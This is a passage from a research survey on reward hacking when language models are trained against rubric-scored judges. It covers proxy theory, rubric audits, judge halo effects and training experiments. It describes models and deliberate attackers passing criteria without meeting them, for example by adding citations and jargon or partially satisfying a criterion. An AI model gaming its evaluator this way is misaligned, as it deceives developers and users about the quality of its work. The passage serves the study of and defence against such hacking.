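*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers proxies that omit nothing. Its "tradeoff proxy" rises with every quality that people care about and differs from true value only in how it trades one quality against another. In the paper's example, an AI system runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. On a fixed budget, better ingredients mean fewer meals. If the system favours volume strongly enough, it will sacrifice satisfaction completely, even though it has accurate data on satisfaction and would always prefer more of it for the same number of meals.

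The general result concerns the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no quality can improve without another getting worse. When the possible states are bounded, optimising some tradeoff proxy lowers value to a given level or below if and only if the frontier contains a state with value that low. Covering every quality therefore guarantees that optimisation reaches the frontier, but not that it balances the qualities well.

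Under the squared budget, optimising a weighted sum of the four attributes makes each one proportional to its weight. If the true weights are equal but the proxy counts one attribute double, the final value is 18.9 instead of 20. If the proxy counts that attribute five times, the final value is 15.1, below the starting 16. At ten times, it is 12.8, less than the 14.1 from ignoring two attributes and weighting the others correctly. Moderate errors in weighting reduce the value only slightly, as they did for Dawes's predictors, but a rubric that includes every attribute can still do worse than one that omits some if its weights are far enough off.

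Cross and colleagues also examine proxies that agree with true value almost everywhere. In one example, a controller sets two railway switches for two trains. It values three of the four settings as the humans do, but gives its highest value to the fourth, in which the trains crash. They prove a similar result for continuous worlds. For any required level of agreement on sampled states, short of perfect agreement, some proxy meets the requirement but peaks at the worst possible state. The peak can be so narrow that sampling almost never finds it. A judge that agrees with experts on 99% of test answers could likewise overrate some bad answers that a model later learns to produce in training.

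These proofs show that such proxies exist, but not that they are likely. Cross and colleagues say that the proxy in their continuous proof is not natural, and that estimating the risk would require knowing which proxies training tends to produce. In their tradeoff model, reaching the worst state also requires an oddly shaped set of possibilities.

### Weaker incentives when some work goes unmeasured

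Economists studied the same problem in employment. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics of the idea feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. In the model, a worker divides effort between a measured and an unmeasured task, and the employer chooses how large a bonus to pay per unit of measured performance. When the worker does some of both, the best bonus is

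bonus = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of an extra unit of effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. The C terms describe how the worker's cost of effort increases, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. The denominator accounts for the worker's risk aversion (r) and measurement noise (σ²), and equals 1 when measurement is perfect.

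The numerator is the value of the measured work minus the value of what it displaces. Suppose measurement is perfect, both tasks are worth 1 per unit, and each unit of measured work displaces half a unit of the other. The best bonus is then 0.5, compared with 1 if nothing were displaced. If the unmeasured task is worth twice as much, the best bonus is zero. If both tasks are worth 1 but support each other, with a displacement of −0.5, the best bonus rises to 1.5. A developer can therefore train harder when the qualities it scores tend to improve along with the omitted ones than when the two compete.

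Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case in which the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus. A homeowner can easily check whether a builder finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without those qualities. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do a certain amount of work willingly and will divide it as instructed. Any bonus for punctuality would then lead the builder to put all of that effort into meeting the deadline.

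A language model has no wage and doesn't tire, but the comparison is useful because a model already writes reasonable answers before any training on rubrics. The equivalent of a smaller bonus is fewer training steps or a stronger penalty for straying from the original model. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, so that strong incentives for the measured tasks don't draw effort away from the rest. Developers could similarly train hard on requests that a rubric covers almost completely, such as extracting dates from a contract, and lightly on requests for advice. The separation would be less complete than between two employees, because both kinds of training change the same model.

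### Why safe omissions are rare

The cleaning robot that Skalse and colleagues describe could safely ignore the kitchen when it earned reward for the other two rooms, but only because it either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose instead that it cleans each room with some probability. Cleaning the attic half the time and nothing else earns an average reward of 0.5 and is worth 0.5. Cleaning the attic 40% of the time and the kitchen always earns 0.4 but is worth 1.4. The proxy now gives the worse behaviour a higher score, so it is hackable.

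Language models are like this second robot, because they choose words at random from probabilities that training adjusts gradually. Skalse and colleagues prove that when behaviour can vary continuously, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviours exactly as the true objective does, or if either the proxy or the true objective rates all behaviours equally. This holds even if we consider only behaviours that score close to the maximum on the proxy. When the list of behaviours is finite, useful unhackable proxies always exist, so choosing among a few finished models is safer in principle than training one.

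Equal weights can be unsafe even with a finite list. If the three rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a robot that earns the same reward for each will never prefer a worse set of rooms to a better one. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the robot prefers the attic and bedroom, together worth 2.5, to the kitchen alone.

This standard is very strict, since one wrongly ordered pair of behaviours is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if training would never lead from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues point out that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking, and suggest that future definitions account for how likely training is to encounter each behaviour.

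### How far a correlation can be trusted

*Correlated Proxies* takes a more practical approach. Its main theorem gives a lower limit on how much value changes when the behaviour does:

gain in value ≥ (gain in score − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)) / ρ

Both gains are in standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between score and value, all measured on the original model's behaviour. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new model's behaviour has moved from the original's. It is zero if nothing has changed, and grows quickly as the new model produces more of the outputs that the original rarely produced.

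The theorem applies to picking the best of n answers, for which χ² is n²/(2n − 1) − 1. Suppose the answers are scored with the four-item rubric that correlates at 0.92 with the value of sixteen qualities. For the best of 16 answers, χ² is 7.3 and the guaranteed gain is 0.78 standard deviations, about half the 1.63 expected with bell curves. For the best of 100, χ² is 49 and the lower limit is negative, so the correlation alone no longer rules out a loss. With a correlation of 0.50, no gain is guaranteed even at 16 answers.

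*Correlated Proxies* also tests penalties for straying from the original behaviour. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars in the traffic simulation blocked the motorway's on-ramps, which kept the motorway moving while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. True reward fell from −2,280 to −57,380. With the best penalty it rose instead to −1,150, close to the −930 achieved by training on the true objective. In a chatbot experiment, where a larger reward model stood in for true value, the score fell from 16.4 to 9.2 without a penalty. It rose to 16.8 with the usual penalty, based on KL divergence, and to 16.9 with one based on χ². The penalties prevented the collapse in these experiments, but they improved the chatbot only slightly over the starting model.

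The type of penalty matters more when a system takes many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy put weight on saving insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the original policy in its individual actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in the situations the policy reached led to better results than the original policy, but penalising changes in individual actions did not. The two penalties are equivalent for single chatbot answers but not for AI agents that work through long tasks.

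Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, identify a case in which the usual KL penalty fails. They treat the score as true value plus an error. If errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge ones are rare but not vanishingly rare, a model can reach any average score while staying almost identical to the original and providing no more value. Suppose one in a billion of the original model's answers scores 10,000. Raising that rate to one in a thousand, while leaving the other answers unchanged, adds 10 to the average score at a KL divergence of only about 0.013.

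If errors are light-tailed and independent of value, this can't happen, and weakening the penalty lets value grow without limit in their model. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found score distributions that looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. If 1% of answers had used the best text they found, the average score would have risen by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.

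Rubric scores have an advantage here because a weighted share of criteria can't exceed 1, and Kwa and colleagues name bounded rewards as a way to prevent this kind of failure. The assumption that error is independent of value is a bigger problem for rubrics. In one of their counterexamples, errors average zero at every level of value but occur only among middling answers. The highest scores then go to middling answers with large errors, however strong the optimisation. They suspect that this kind of dependence explains why earlier experiments found overoptimisation even though reward models seem to be light-tailed. Omitted qualities are an obvious source of such dependence, because the error in a rubric score consists partly of the qualities the model is neglecting.

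### Changing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose replacing the proxy as the situation changes. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the value gained per unit of budget spent on it. In the squared-budget example, once the measured attributes reach 7 and the omitted ones fall to 1, the omitted attributes are seven times as sensitive as the measured ones. Switching to a proxy that rewards the omitted attributes at that point would raise value again.

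Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy made up of the most sensitive qualities improves value for small changes, as long as optimisation doesn't waste resources. If the proxy always includes the most and least sensitive qualities, and all other qualities stay fixed, repeatedly updating it leads to the best possible state. Holding the omitted qualities fixed prevents harm even if the proxy never changes. But if optimisation can destroy resources, the only safe choice is to switch the system off at once.

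Neth replies that this remedy assumes the original problem is already solved, because anyone who could carry it out would have little need for a proxy. Any quality may become the most sensitive one, so someone must be able to measure all of them. Calculating sensitivities also requires measuring true value, and holding the omitted qualities fixed requires monitoring them.

The reply refutes the guarantee of reaching the best state, but it is a weaker objection to updating in general. Training may require millions of scores, while revising the rubric might need only a few hundred answers assessed in depth. Physicians who can't grade every answer may still notice that a model has stopped mentioning side effects. Neth accepts that changing the proxy can sometimes prevent failure. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired proxy is not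 hackable under the less strict definition in *Correlated Proxies*. No such repair can account for qualities that nobody can observe.

### Stopping early

Limiting optimisation requires less knowledge. In the squared-budget example with two attributes measured, stopping when the proxy reaches 90% of its maximum leaves value at 18.9, compared with 14.1 at the maximum. In the exponential example with a lower bound of −20, the same rule gives −1.4 instead of −19.1. This is still worse than the starting state, which was already the best possible, but it avoids most of the loss. In both examples, value falls by far the fastest over the last few per cent of the score.

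Another way to limit optimisation is to use a quantilizer, which chooses at random from the best-scoring fraction of options instead of taking the best one. Cross and colleagues and Skalse and colleagues both mention it as an alternative to maximising. Picking at random from the top tenth makes any bad answer at most ten times as likely as it was originally, whereas picking the best of 100 can make it almost 100 times as likely. The drawback is a smaller gain when the score is reliable. If scores follow a bell curve, answers in the top tenth average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for the best of 100.

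Neth's version, which he calls "chill optimization", is to stop when true value starts to fall, improve the proxy and try again. This requires knowing only whether value is rising or falling, not by how much. Even that can be difficult, he notes, because the effects may be delayed and value may fall for unrelated reasons. In the squared-budget example, value peaks when the proxy has reached 82% of its maximum. A developer who checks with users only after training has finished will find that value has dropped from 16 to 14.1, and may discard a rubric that would have raised it to 19.7 if training had stopped at the peak.

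## Audits: how many independent qualities rubrics measure

A short rubric can track user value closely only when good qualities tend to occur together. Researchers can check an existing rubric for this without training a model by collecting answers, having a judge grade each one on every criterion, and measuring how closely the scores rise and fall together. The scores may move together because the qualities really do, as when clearer answers are also more accurate, or because the judge forms one overall impression of an answer and grades every criterion to match it.

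### Counting independent qualities

Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden variables, or factors, that would produce the correlations between every pair of criteria. Each criterion has a loading on each factor, which measures how closely the criterion follows that factor. If five criteria each have a loading of 0.97 on a single factor and share nothing else, every pair correlates at about 0.94 (0.97 × 0.97), and one number can carry nearly all the information in the five scores.

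Effective dimensionality turns this idea into a count. Any K scores can be rewritten as K weighted mixtures of the originals that are uncorrelated with one another. The first mixture captures as much of the variation as possible, the second as much as possible of what remains, and so on. The variances of these mixtures are the eigenvalues of the scores' covariance matrix. If p₁ to pₖ are the eigenvalues' shares of the total variance, then

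effective dimensionality = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The effective dimensionality is K when all the shares are equal and 1 when one mixture accounts for all the variation. Two equally variable criteria with a correlation of 0.5 have shares of 0.75 and 0.25, which gives 1.75. For five equally variable criteria, it is 5 if they are unrelated, 2.9 if every pair correlates at 0.6, and 1.3 if every pair correlates at 0.93.

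A high effective dimensionality can reflect noise in the scores rather than independent qualities. If a judge graded twenty criteria at random, the scores would be unrelated and the effective dimensionality would be close to 20. The measure also covers only the criteria in the rubric, so it can't show how many qualities the rubric omits.

### Five criteria on Arena-Hard Auto

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) audited Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena. A judge compares each model's answer with one from a fixed baseline model. In this study, the judge first compared the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, using five levels from much better to much worse. It then considered how much each criterion should count for that question and gave an overall verdict. The rank correlation, averaged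 over four judges, was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria.

Some of that correlation is probably real. The models ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. A model that can barely write a coherent paragraph does badly on nearly everything, so even a flawless judge's scores would be highly correlated. The judge's instructions also linked correctness and conciseness by stating that short answers typically score higher on both. Comparing models of similar ability would better test whether judges can tell the criteria apart.

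Feuer and colleagues also measured how well the five criterion scores predict the overall verdict. They first used a weighted sum of the scores, then a formula that also included their squares and products. The table shows how much of the variation in the verdict the better formula left unexplained.

| Judge | Variation in the verdict left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
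| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–90.5% |

These figures don't mean that the judges ignored the rubric to the same extent. The judges were instructed to weight the criteria differently for different questions, so no single formula could reproduce the verdicts of even a judge that followed the instructions perfectly. Technical failures probably contributed too. In the two settings behind the figures for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning, the software could not extract a score from 13% to 17% of the judgments and recorded "no preference" instead. The rest could be random error, or the judge could have responded to something important that none of the five criteria covers. In the second case, the verdict might be closer to user value than the rubric score is, but the audit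 can't distinguish between these explanations.

Judges scored conciseness fairly distinctly from the other criteria but largely ignored it in the verdict. So when a judge, rather than a fixed formula, combines the scores, scoring a quality doesn't guarantee that it affects the verdict.

The benchmark's published rankings hide these problems. Arena-Hard Auto converts the judgments into one rating per model, and at that level the criteria explain 99.8% of the variation in the overall rating. Feuer and colleagues consider this stability illusory. Averaging over hundreds of questions cancels much of the noise in individual judgments, and a formula with five predictors can easily fit a dozen or so models. That averaging can help a developer choose between models, but reinforcement learning rewards individual answers, so noise in single judgments affects it directly.

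All four judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may follow a rubric more closely. GPT-4o-mini's lead over DeepSeek-R1-32B shows how much the choice of judge matters, even with the same rubric.

### The halo effect

The halo effect is a rater's tendency to let an overall impression influence the grades for separate qualities. Suppose five qualities are unrelated and equally variable, and a judge adds the same overall impression to all five scores. If the impression varies as much as each quality does, every pair of scores correlates at 0.5, and effective dimensionality falls from 5 to 3.4. An auditor who assumed that the correlation came from the qualities themselves would conclude that the measured qualities are good evidence about the omitted ones, even though they provide none.

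The halo effect can also help when a rubric omits a quality such as accuracy. A judge whose overall impression includes accuracy may give an inaccurate answer a lower clarity score, and so penalise a fault that no criterion covers. A different judge may not compensate for the omission in this way.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured halo in twelve model judges, using preregistered hypotheses and analysis. The judges graded 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on the exam's five official competencies. A statistical model predicted each score from the essay's general quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the competency. Sunkavalli defined halo as the average correlation between competencies in the part of the scores that the statistical model failed to predict.

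Halo averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. The earlier Nova Lite scored only 0.25, so upgrading a judge can nearly double its halo. The usual check, how well a judge's total scores correlate with human scores, would have missed these differences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Nova 2 Lite were at opposite ends of the range, but their correlations were almost the same, at 0.51 and 0.50.

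It is unclear whether model judges show more halo than people. The registered analysis compared the twelve judges with trained human raters who had graded different essays, in English, on different traits. The human raters' halo averaged about 0.15. The judges exceeded that by slightly more than the 0.10 threshold Sunkavalli had set, which suggested that they had more halo.

Sunkavalli then had the judges grade the same English essays on the same traits as the humans, and put everyone's scores into one statistical model for each set of essays. This time the judges showed less halo than the humans, reversing the earlier result. On one set, the judges' median halo was 0.19, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the other, it was 0.37, against 0.53 and 0.59. The human scores had not changed, but when the statistical model contained only those scores, the humans' halo had been between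 0 and 0.26.

This is probably because the model estimates an essay's general quality from all its scores, and the eleven judges outnumber the two humans. When a human likes an essay more than the judges do, all of that person's scores for it are higher than predicted, which looks like halo. The second comparison may therefore favour the judges. Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved and warns against comparing halo figures from studies that calibrate differently.

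Grading each competency in a separate request reduced halo in five of the six cheaper judges that Sunkavalli tried, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16. This test was exploratory, and separate grading requires more requests. Separate grading may also remove some of halo's accidental protection against false claims, since a judge that scores only clarity may be less likely to penalize them. When Feuer and colleagues had judges score criteria separately, absolute scores changed a lot, but the ranking of models stayed largely the same.

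### Expert graders and overlapping criteria

Human experts' scores also overlap, even on criteria meant to be distinct. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) tested three AI research agents on 70 management consulting tasks. Former consultants graded the 210 responses from 0 to 3 on data integrity, analytical rigour, relevance and focus, execution precision, and format. A consultant with more than 15 years' experience had revised the rubric to remove overlaps between criteria and leave no gaps.

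The five criteria still had an average correlation of about 0.60. The correlation was highest between data integrity and execution precision, at 0.74, and lowest between data integrity and format, at 0.45. Asthana and colleagues infer two or three underlying factors but did not run a formal factor analysis. Their published correlations give an effective dimensionality of about 2.9, which fits their estimate. Here too the cause is uncertain. Some errors really do affect more than one criterion, since an agent that misreads a source file will get both the data and the calculations wrong. But a single expert gave all five grades for each response, so a halo effect could also have contributed.

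Although the criteria overlapped on average, they were not interchangeable. To pass, a response needed an average of at least 2.5, no zeros, and success on at least 80% of a separate list of yes/no checks. Of the 59 responses that met the 80% requirement, twelve scored below 2 on exactly one criterion, which was execution precision in five cases, data integrity in four and format in three. None of the twelve passed. Asthana and colleagues conclude that each of these three criteria can by itself cause a response to fail.

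That conclusion is a little too strong, because some of the twelve might have failed anyway. Thirteen other responses scored at least 2 on every criterion and still missed the required average. But the cases show why a developer shouldn't drop a criterion just because it correlates with the others. Format had one of the weakest correlations with passing, at 0.35, yet a quarter of these near misses failed on format alone. A correlation mostly reflects ordinary cases, while a separate criterion is most useful for an unusual answer with one serious fault.

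### Comparing six sources of rubrics

The widest audit, in *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), compares the paper's own method of producing reusable rubrics, which apply to many prompts, with five others. Inverse CAI, Auto-Rubric, AutoRule and CritiQ derive criteria from pairs of answers in which one was preferred, and AgentEval derives them from a description of the task.

Roy and colleagues also use pairs of answers. For each of 1,000 pairs, a model lists 5 to 15 differences between the two answers, and they repeatedly merge similar items. Two criteria count as the same only if no answer could score high on one and low on the other. On UltraFeedback, this reduced 3,151 candidate criteria to 711. They kept the 40 that at least ten candidates supported, then selected 20 of those for importance and variety.

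They applied all six methods to four collections of preferences. The table gives the average number of criteria, the effective dimensionality on UltraFeedback, how often a judge using the rubric picked the preferred answer, and the fool rate, which is the share of deliberately exploitative answers that received a high score.

| Source of rubric | Criteria (average) | Effective dimensionality on UltraFeedback | Preference accuracy | Fool rate |
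|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | 2.8 | 4, from 4 criteria | 67.5% | 52% |
| AgentEval | 4 | 3, from 4 criteria | 68.2% | 33% |
| CritiQ | 5.8 | 7, from 9 criteria | 68.1% | 44% |
| Auto-Rubric | 20 | 10, from 20 criteria | 68.7% | 30% |
| Roy and colleagues | 20 | 15, from 20 criteria | 65.0% | 46% |
| AutoRule | 26.2 | 18, from 25 criteria | 68.2% | 50% |

Longer rubrics generally had more independent directions, but rubrics of the same length could differ. Auto-Rubric and Roy and colleagues' own rubric each had 20 criteria, but their effective dimensionalities were 10 and 15. Auto-Rubric's was probably lower because most of its criteria rarely apply, so a few account for most of the variation. On a typical UltraFeedback prompt, only 3% of its criteria were relevant, or fewer than one of the 20. In Roy and colleagues' rubric, between 11 and 12 criteria applied to a typical prompt. Overlap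 doesn't explain Auto-Rubric's lower figure, because its criteria had the lowest average correlation of all, at 0.08. If they had all varied equally, correlations that low would give about 19 directions.

Criteria can produce scores that vary in many independent directions and still be poorly written. Three model judges checked whether each criterion measured a single behaviour, contained no contradictions, could be assessed from the conversation, described high and low scores concretely, and made clear when it applied. AutoRule had the highest effective dimensionality, but on average its criteria passed only 2.1 of these five checks, compared with 4.4 for CritiQ's. A criterion that mixes two behaviours or leaves its scope unclear can still produce scores unlike any other criterion's, partly because judges have to guess what it means.

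### What preference accuracy misses

Preference accuracy differed little between rubrics. Judges picked the preferred answer about 68% of the time with both a rubric of about three criteria and one of 26. The correlation formula predicts this when qualities go together, but Roy and colleagues also tested the judges without a rubric. They used three judges and two prompt formats, and in one of the six combinations the judge often refused to answer without a rubric. In the other five, accuracy without a rubric averaged 68.7%, about the same as with the best rubrics. The judges apparently applied a standard of their own, and most rubrics neither improved it nor made it much worse.

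The average also obscures large differences between collections. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge throughout, most rubrics reached about 82% on UltraFeedback but only 56% to 58% on questions from expert users of Chatbot Arena. UltraFeedback's preferences come from a model's ratings, so the higher figure partly measures how often two models agree.

Roy and colleagues' rubric had more independent directions than any other except AutoRule's, yet judges did slightly worse with it than with no rubric. Their method selected criteria on which answers often differed, without checking which answers people preferred. For example, many pairs of answers differ in brevity, but people prefer the shorter answer only about half the time. When Roy and colleagues kept only criteria on which the preferred answer usually scored higher, accuracy rose from 65.0% to 68.6%. Effective dimensionality on UltraFeedback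 fell from 15 to 11, and the share of criteria relevant to a typical prompt fell from 58% to 34%.

Whether that is an improvement depends on the rubric's purpose, because this selection drops qualities on which users are evenly split, as averaging their ratings does.

### Answers written to fool the judge

The fool rate covers answers that people would rarely encounter by chance. For each criterion, one model wrote 500 answers meant to score highly while violating the criterion's purpose. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 10. If an answer scored 7 or more, a third model decided whether it was a genuine success or an exploit, without seeing the score or the first model's strategy. The fool rate is the share of all attempts that scored at least 7 and that the third model judged to be exploits.

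The average attack success rate did not fall steadily as rubrics got longer. It was 33% for AgentEval's 4 criteria, 30% for Auto-Rubric's 20, and 50% for AutoRule's 26. Adding criteria therefore didn't make the average criterion more robust. But the experiment attacked one criterion at a time, so it didn't measure how easily an answer could get a high total score. An answer that exploits one of Auto-Rubric's criteria might do badly on the other 19, so a long rubric could be harder to fool as a whole even if each of its criteria is easy to fool.

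Roy and colleagues argue that specific criteria give an attacker a clearer target. One of their criteria requires an answer to base all its claims on reported evidence or established mechanisms. An attacker can imitate this by adding citations and technical vocabulary without supporting any of the claims. A general criterion such as helpfulness has no particular visible signs to imitate. But it is also harder to tell when an answer violates the purpose of a vague criterion, so some of the apparent robustness may exist only because the checker had no firm standard to apply. Auto-Rubric's criteria are very specific, but they apply to so few prompts that the attacker seldom had a good opportunity to exploit them.

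This explanation doesn't fit all the results. Inverse CAI's criteria are few and general, like AgentEval's, yet its fool rate was the highest of the six. The wording of individual criteria seems to matter at least as much as how specific they are.

High agreement between judges didn't mean the criteria were robust either, since several judges can all wrongly conclude that an answer is well supported. AutoRule's criteria produced much higher agreement than Auto-Rubric's (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51 against 0.32), but also a much higher fool rate.

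### Rewriting criteria to close loopholes

Roy and colleagues then tried to make their own criteria harder to exploit. A model examined cases the judge had scored wrongly and proposed changes from a fixed list of seven. It could state when a criterion applies, name features that should earn no credit, cap the score for a serious error, split a criterion in two, replace an abstract phrase with observable behaviour, describe a known trick, or prevent success on one part from making up for failure on another. One example criterion rewarded "strong reasoning ability". The revised version requires the answer to identify its assumptions and show its steps, and caps the score at 2 out of 5 if any step contradicts a stated premise.

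Roy and colleagues accepted a change only if, on separate test cases, it lowered the fool rate without making scores less consistent. Each criterion could have at most 150 words and at most two clauses against gaming. With these limits, the fool rate fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, and agreement between judges barely changed, from 0.531 to 0.519. When they dropped the consistency requirement, the fool rate fell further, to 29.9%, but agreement fell to 0.488.

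Preference accuracy was 65.0% before the rewriting and 64.9% after it. A developer who looked only at that figure would have seen no benefit in the change, though it blocked more than a fifth of the successful exploits. More than a third of the attacks still succeeded. Effective dimensionality also stayed nearly the same, at 14 instead of 15. The rewriting brought the existing criteria closer to their purpose but did not add qualities that the rubric had omitted.

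These figures depend on the model that judged which answers were exploits. Roy and colleagues compared it with three human annotators on only 42 high-scoring answers. The model flagged 16 of the 19 answers that the humans judged to be exploits. It also flagged 6 that the humans considered genuine, mostly ones that were correct but written in a suspicious style. So 73% of its 22 flags were right, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 87%.

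The checker probably overstates the fool rates somewhat, since it counted 22 exploits where people counted 19. The comparison of rates before and after rewriting the criteria is more trustworthy if the checker's errors are similar in both cases, but Roy and colleagues did not test that separately. Rewriting a criterion might lead to answers that are easier or harder for the checker to classify.

### From an audit to a training run

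Even a perfectly measured fool rate would not perfectly predict how a model exploits a rubric in training. The attacker reads a criterion and follows instructions to violate its purpose. A model in training receives only scores, but it can try many thousands of answers and build on whatever works. It may miss tricks that depend on understanding the rubric's wording and find others that no attacker thought of. It also optimises the total score, so it may learn to satisfy the easiest criteria and neglect the rest. Roy and colleagues leave using their rubrics as training rewards to future work.

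Training can also break the correlations that an audit measures, as in causal Goodhart. If an audit found that scores for citing evidence and for making accurate claims were strongly correlated, a developer might keep only the evidence criterion because it is easier to check. A model trained on the shorter rubric could then learn to cite more evidence without becoming more accurate.

The problem is worst for faults that rarely occur before training. Suppose 999 in 1,000 ordinary answers pass the criterion "contains no invented sources". The scores barely vary, so the criterion adds almost nothing to effective dimensionality or preference accuracy, and it looks removable on both measures. But once training rewards a model for citing evidence, this may be the only criterion that penalises inventing sources.

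## Training experiments: judge errors and gaps in the rubric

An audit grades answers that already exist. To find out what a model learns from a rubric, researchers have to train the model on that rubric and then grade its answers by another standard. The choice of standard matters because nobody can measure user value directly.

### How true reward rises and then falls

Later experiments followed the design of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which OpenAI researchers published in 2022, before rubric training became common. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. The proxy score kept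 rising, while the gold score peaked and then fell.

Simple formulas fitted the gold score well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original, then

best of n answers: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

Here α measures how much early optimisation helps, and β how quickly the benefit wears off. Larger proxy models had a smaller β. The researchers chose the first formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

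The two formulas imply that best-of-n is unlikely to go far past the peak in gold score, while a reinforcement learning run can easily do so. With best-of-n, the gold score falls back to its starting level when d is twice its value at the peak. If the peak came when choosing among 150 answers, reaching that point would take about 25 million answers. With reinforcement learning, the gold score falls back to its starting level when d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak. Because d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, a run that peaked at step 1,000 would lose all its gains by about step 2,700, if the formula held that far.

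The same curve appears in methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the formula from reinforcement learning to methods such as direct preference optimisation, which Viswanathan and colleagues used with checklists. Less is known about how much more preference data would help. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 experiments varied the amount of data but did not produce an explicit law for its effect.

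These first experiments could not detect cases where a person's label misses what that person really wanted. The gold model both produced the labels and defined the correct answer, so the labels were right by definition. In rubric training, the rubric may similarly leave out something important. The judge may also misapply the rubric, so an experiment needs a separate check for each problem.

### When the judge is wrong

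Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) made both checks in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 scientific ones, using rubrics from RubricHub. For each subject, they trained the model once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, then graded the answers on the same rubrics.

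On answers from Qwen2.5-7B before any rubric training, the strong judge agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. In medicine, the untrained model met fewer than 30% of the criteria and the weak judge wrongly passed about 10% of all criteria, so roughly a third of the judge's passes were wrong despite the 83% agreement.

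Mahmoud and colleagues define an exploitation rate to see whether training makes this worse. Every 25 training steps, they look at the criteria that the training judge passes but did not pass at the previous check.

exploitation rate = weight of newly passed criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly passed criteria

If the judge newly passes ten equally weighted criteria and all three panel members reject four of them, the rate is 40%. A criterion that only two members reject doesn't count, which keeps the estimate low.

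| Subject | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rises from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rises from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the model's apparent progress was not recognised by any panel member. Using a larger model did not reduce this share. For the versions of Qwen2.5 with 14 and 32 billion parameters, it also started near 39% in medicine and rose by about 25 percentage points.

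Part of this rise may come from how the measure counts new passes. A criterion that the model has really learned to meet tends to keep passing, so it usually counts as a new pass only once. A criterion that the judge wrongly passes on some answers but not others can count repeatedly. Once a model stops improving, these repeats make up more of the new passes, even if the model is no better at exploiting the judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring the share of all criteria that the training judge passes and a stronger judge rejects.

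But other results show the problem is real. Under the weak judge, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. On HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, the medical model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. When trained with the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

The strong judge's remaining errors are harder to interpret, because when the panel rejects a criterion that the strong judge passed, the panel may be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with human experts on other medical and scientific answers. The strong judge matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, with all of them scoring between 79 and 82 on a 100-point measure that weights passes and fails equally. The weak judge scored about 75. Requiring the panel to be unanimous did not improve its match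 with the experts.

### Three ways to pass a criterion without meeting it

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a training judge passed a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. They had one model describe the mistake in each case and another sort the descriptions into types. The three main types were about equally common. An invented question from a patient about to start warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, can illustrate all three.

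In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion. For example, a criterion might require the answer to name two signs of bleeding and say when to call a doctor, and the judge would pass an answer that only named the signs. The judge did this even though its instructions said to pass a criterion only if the answer met every part of it.

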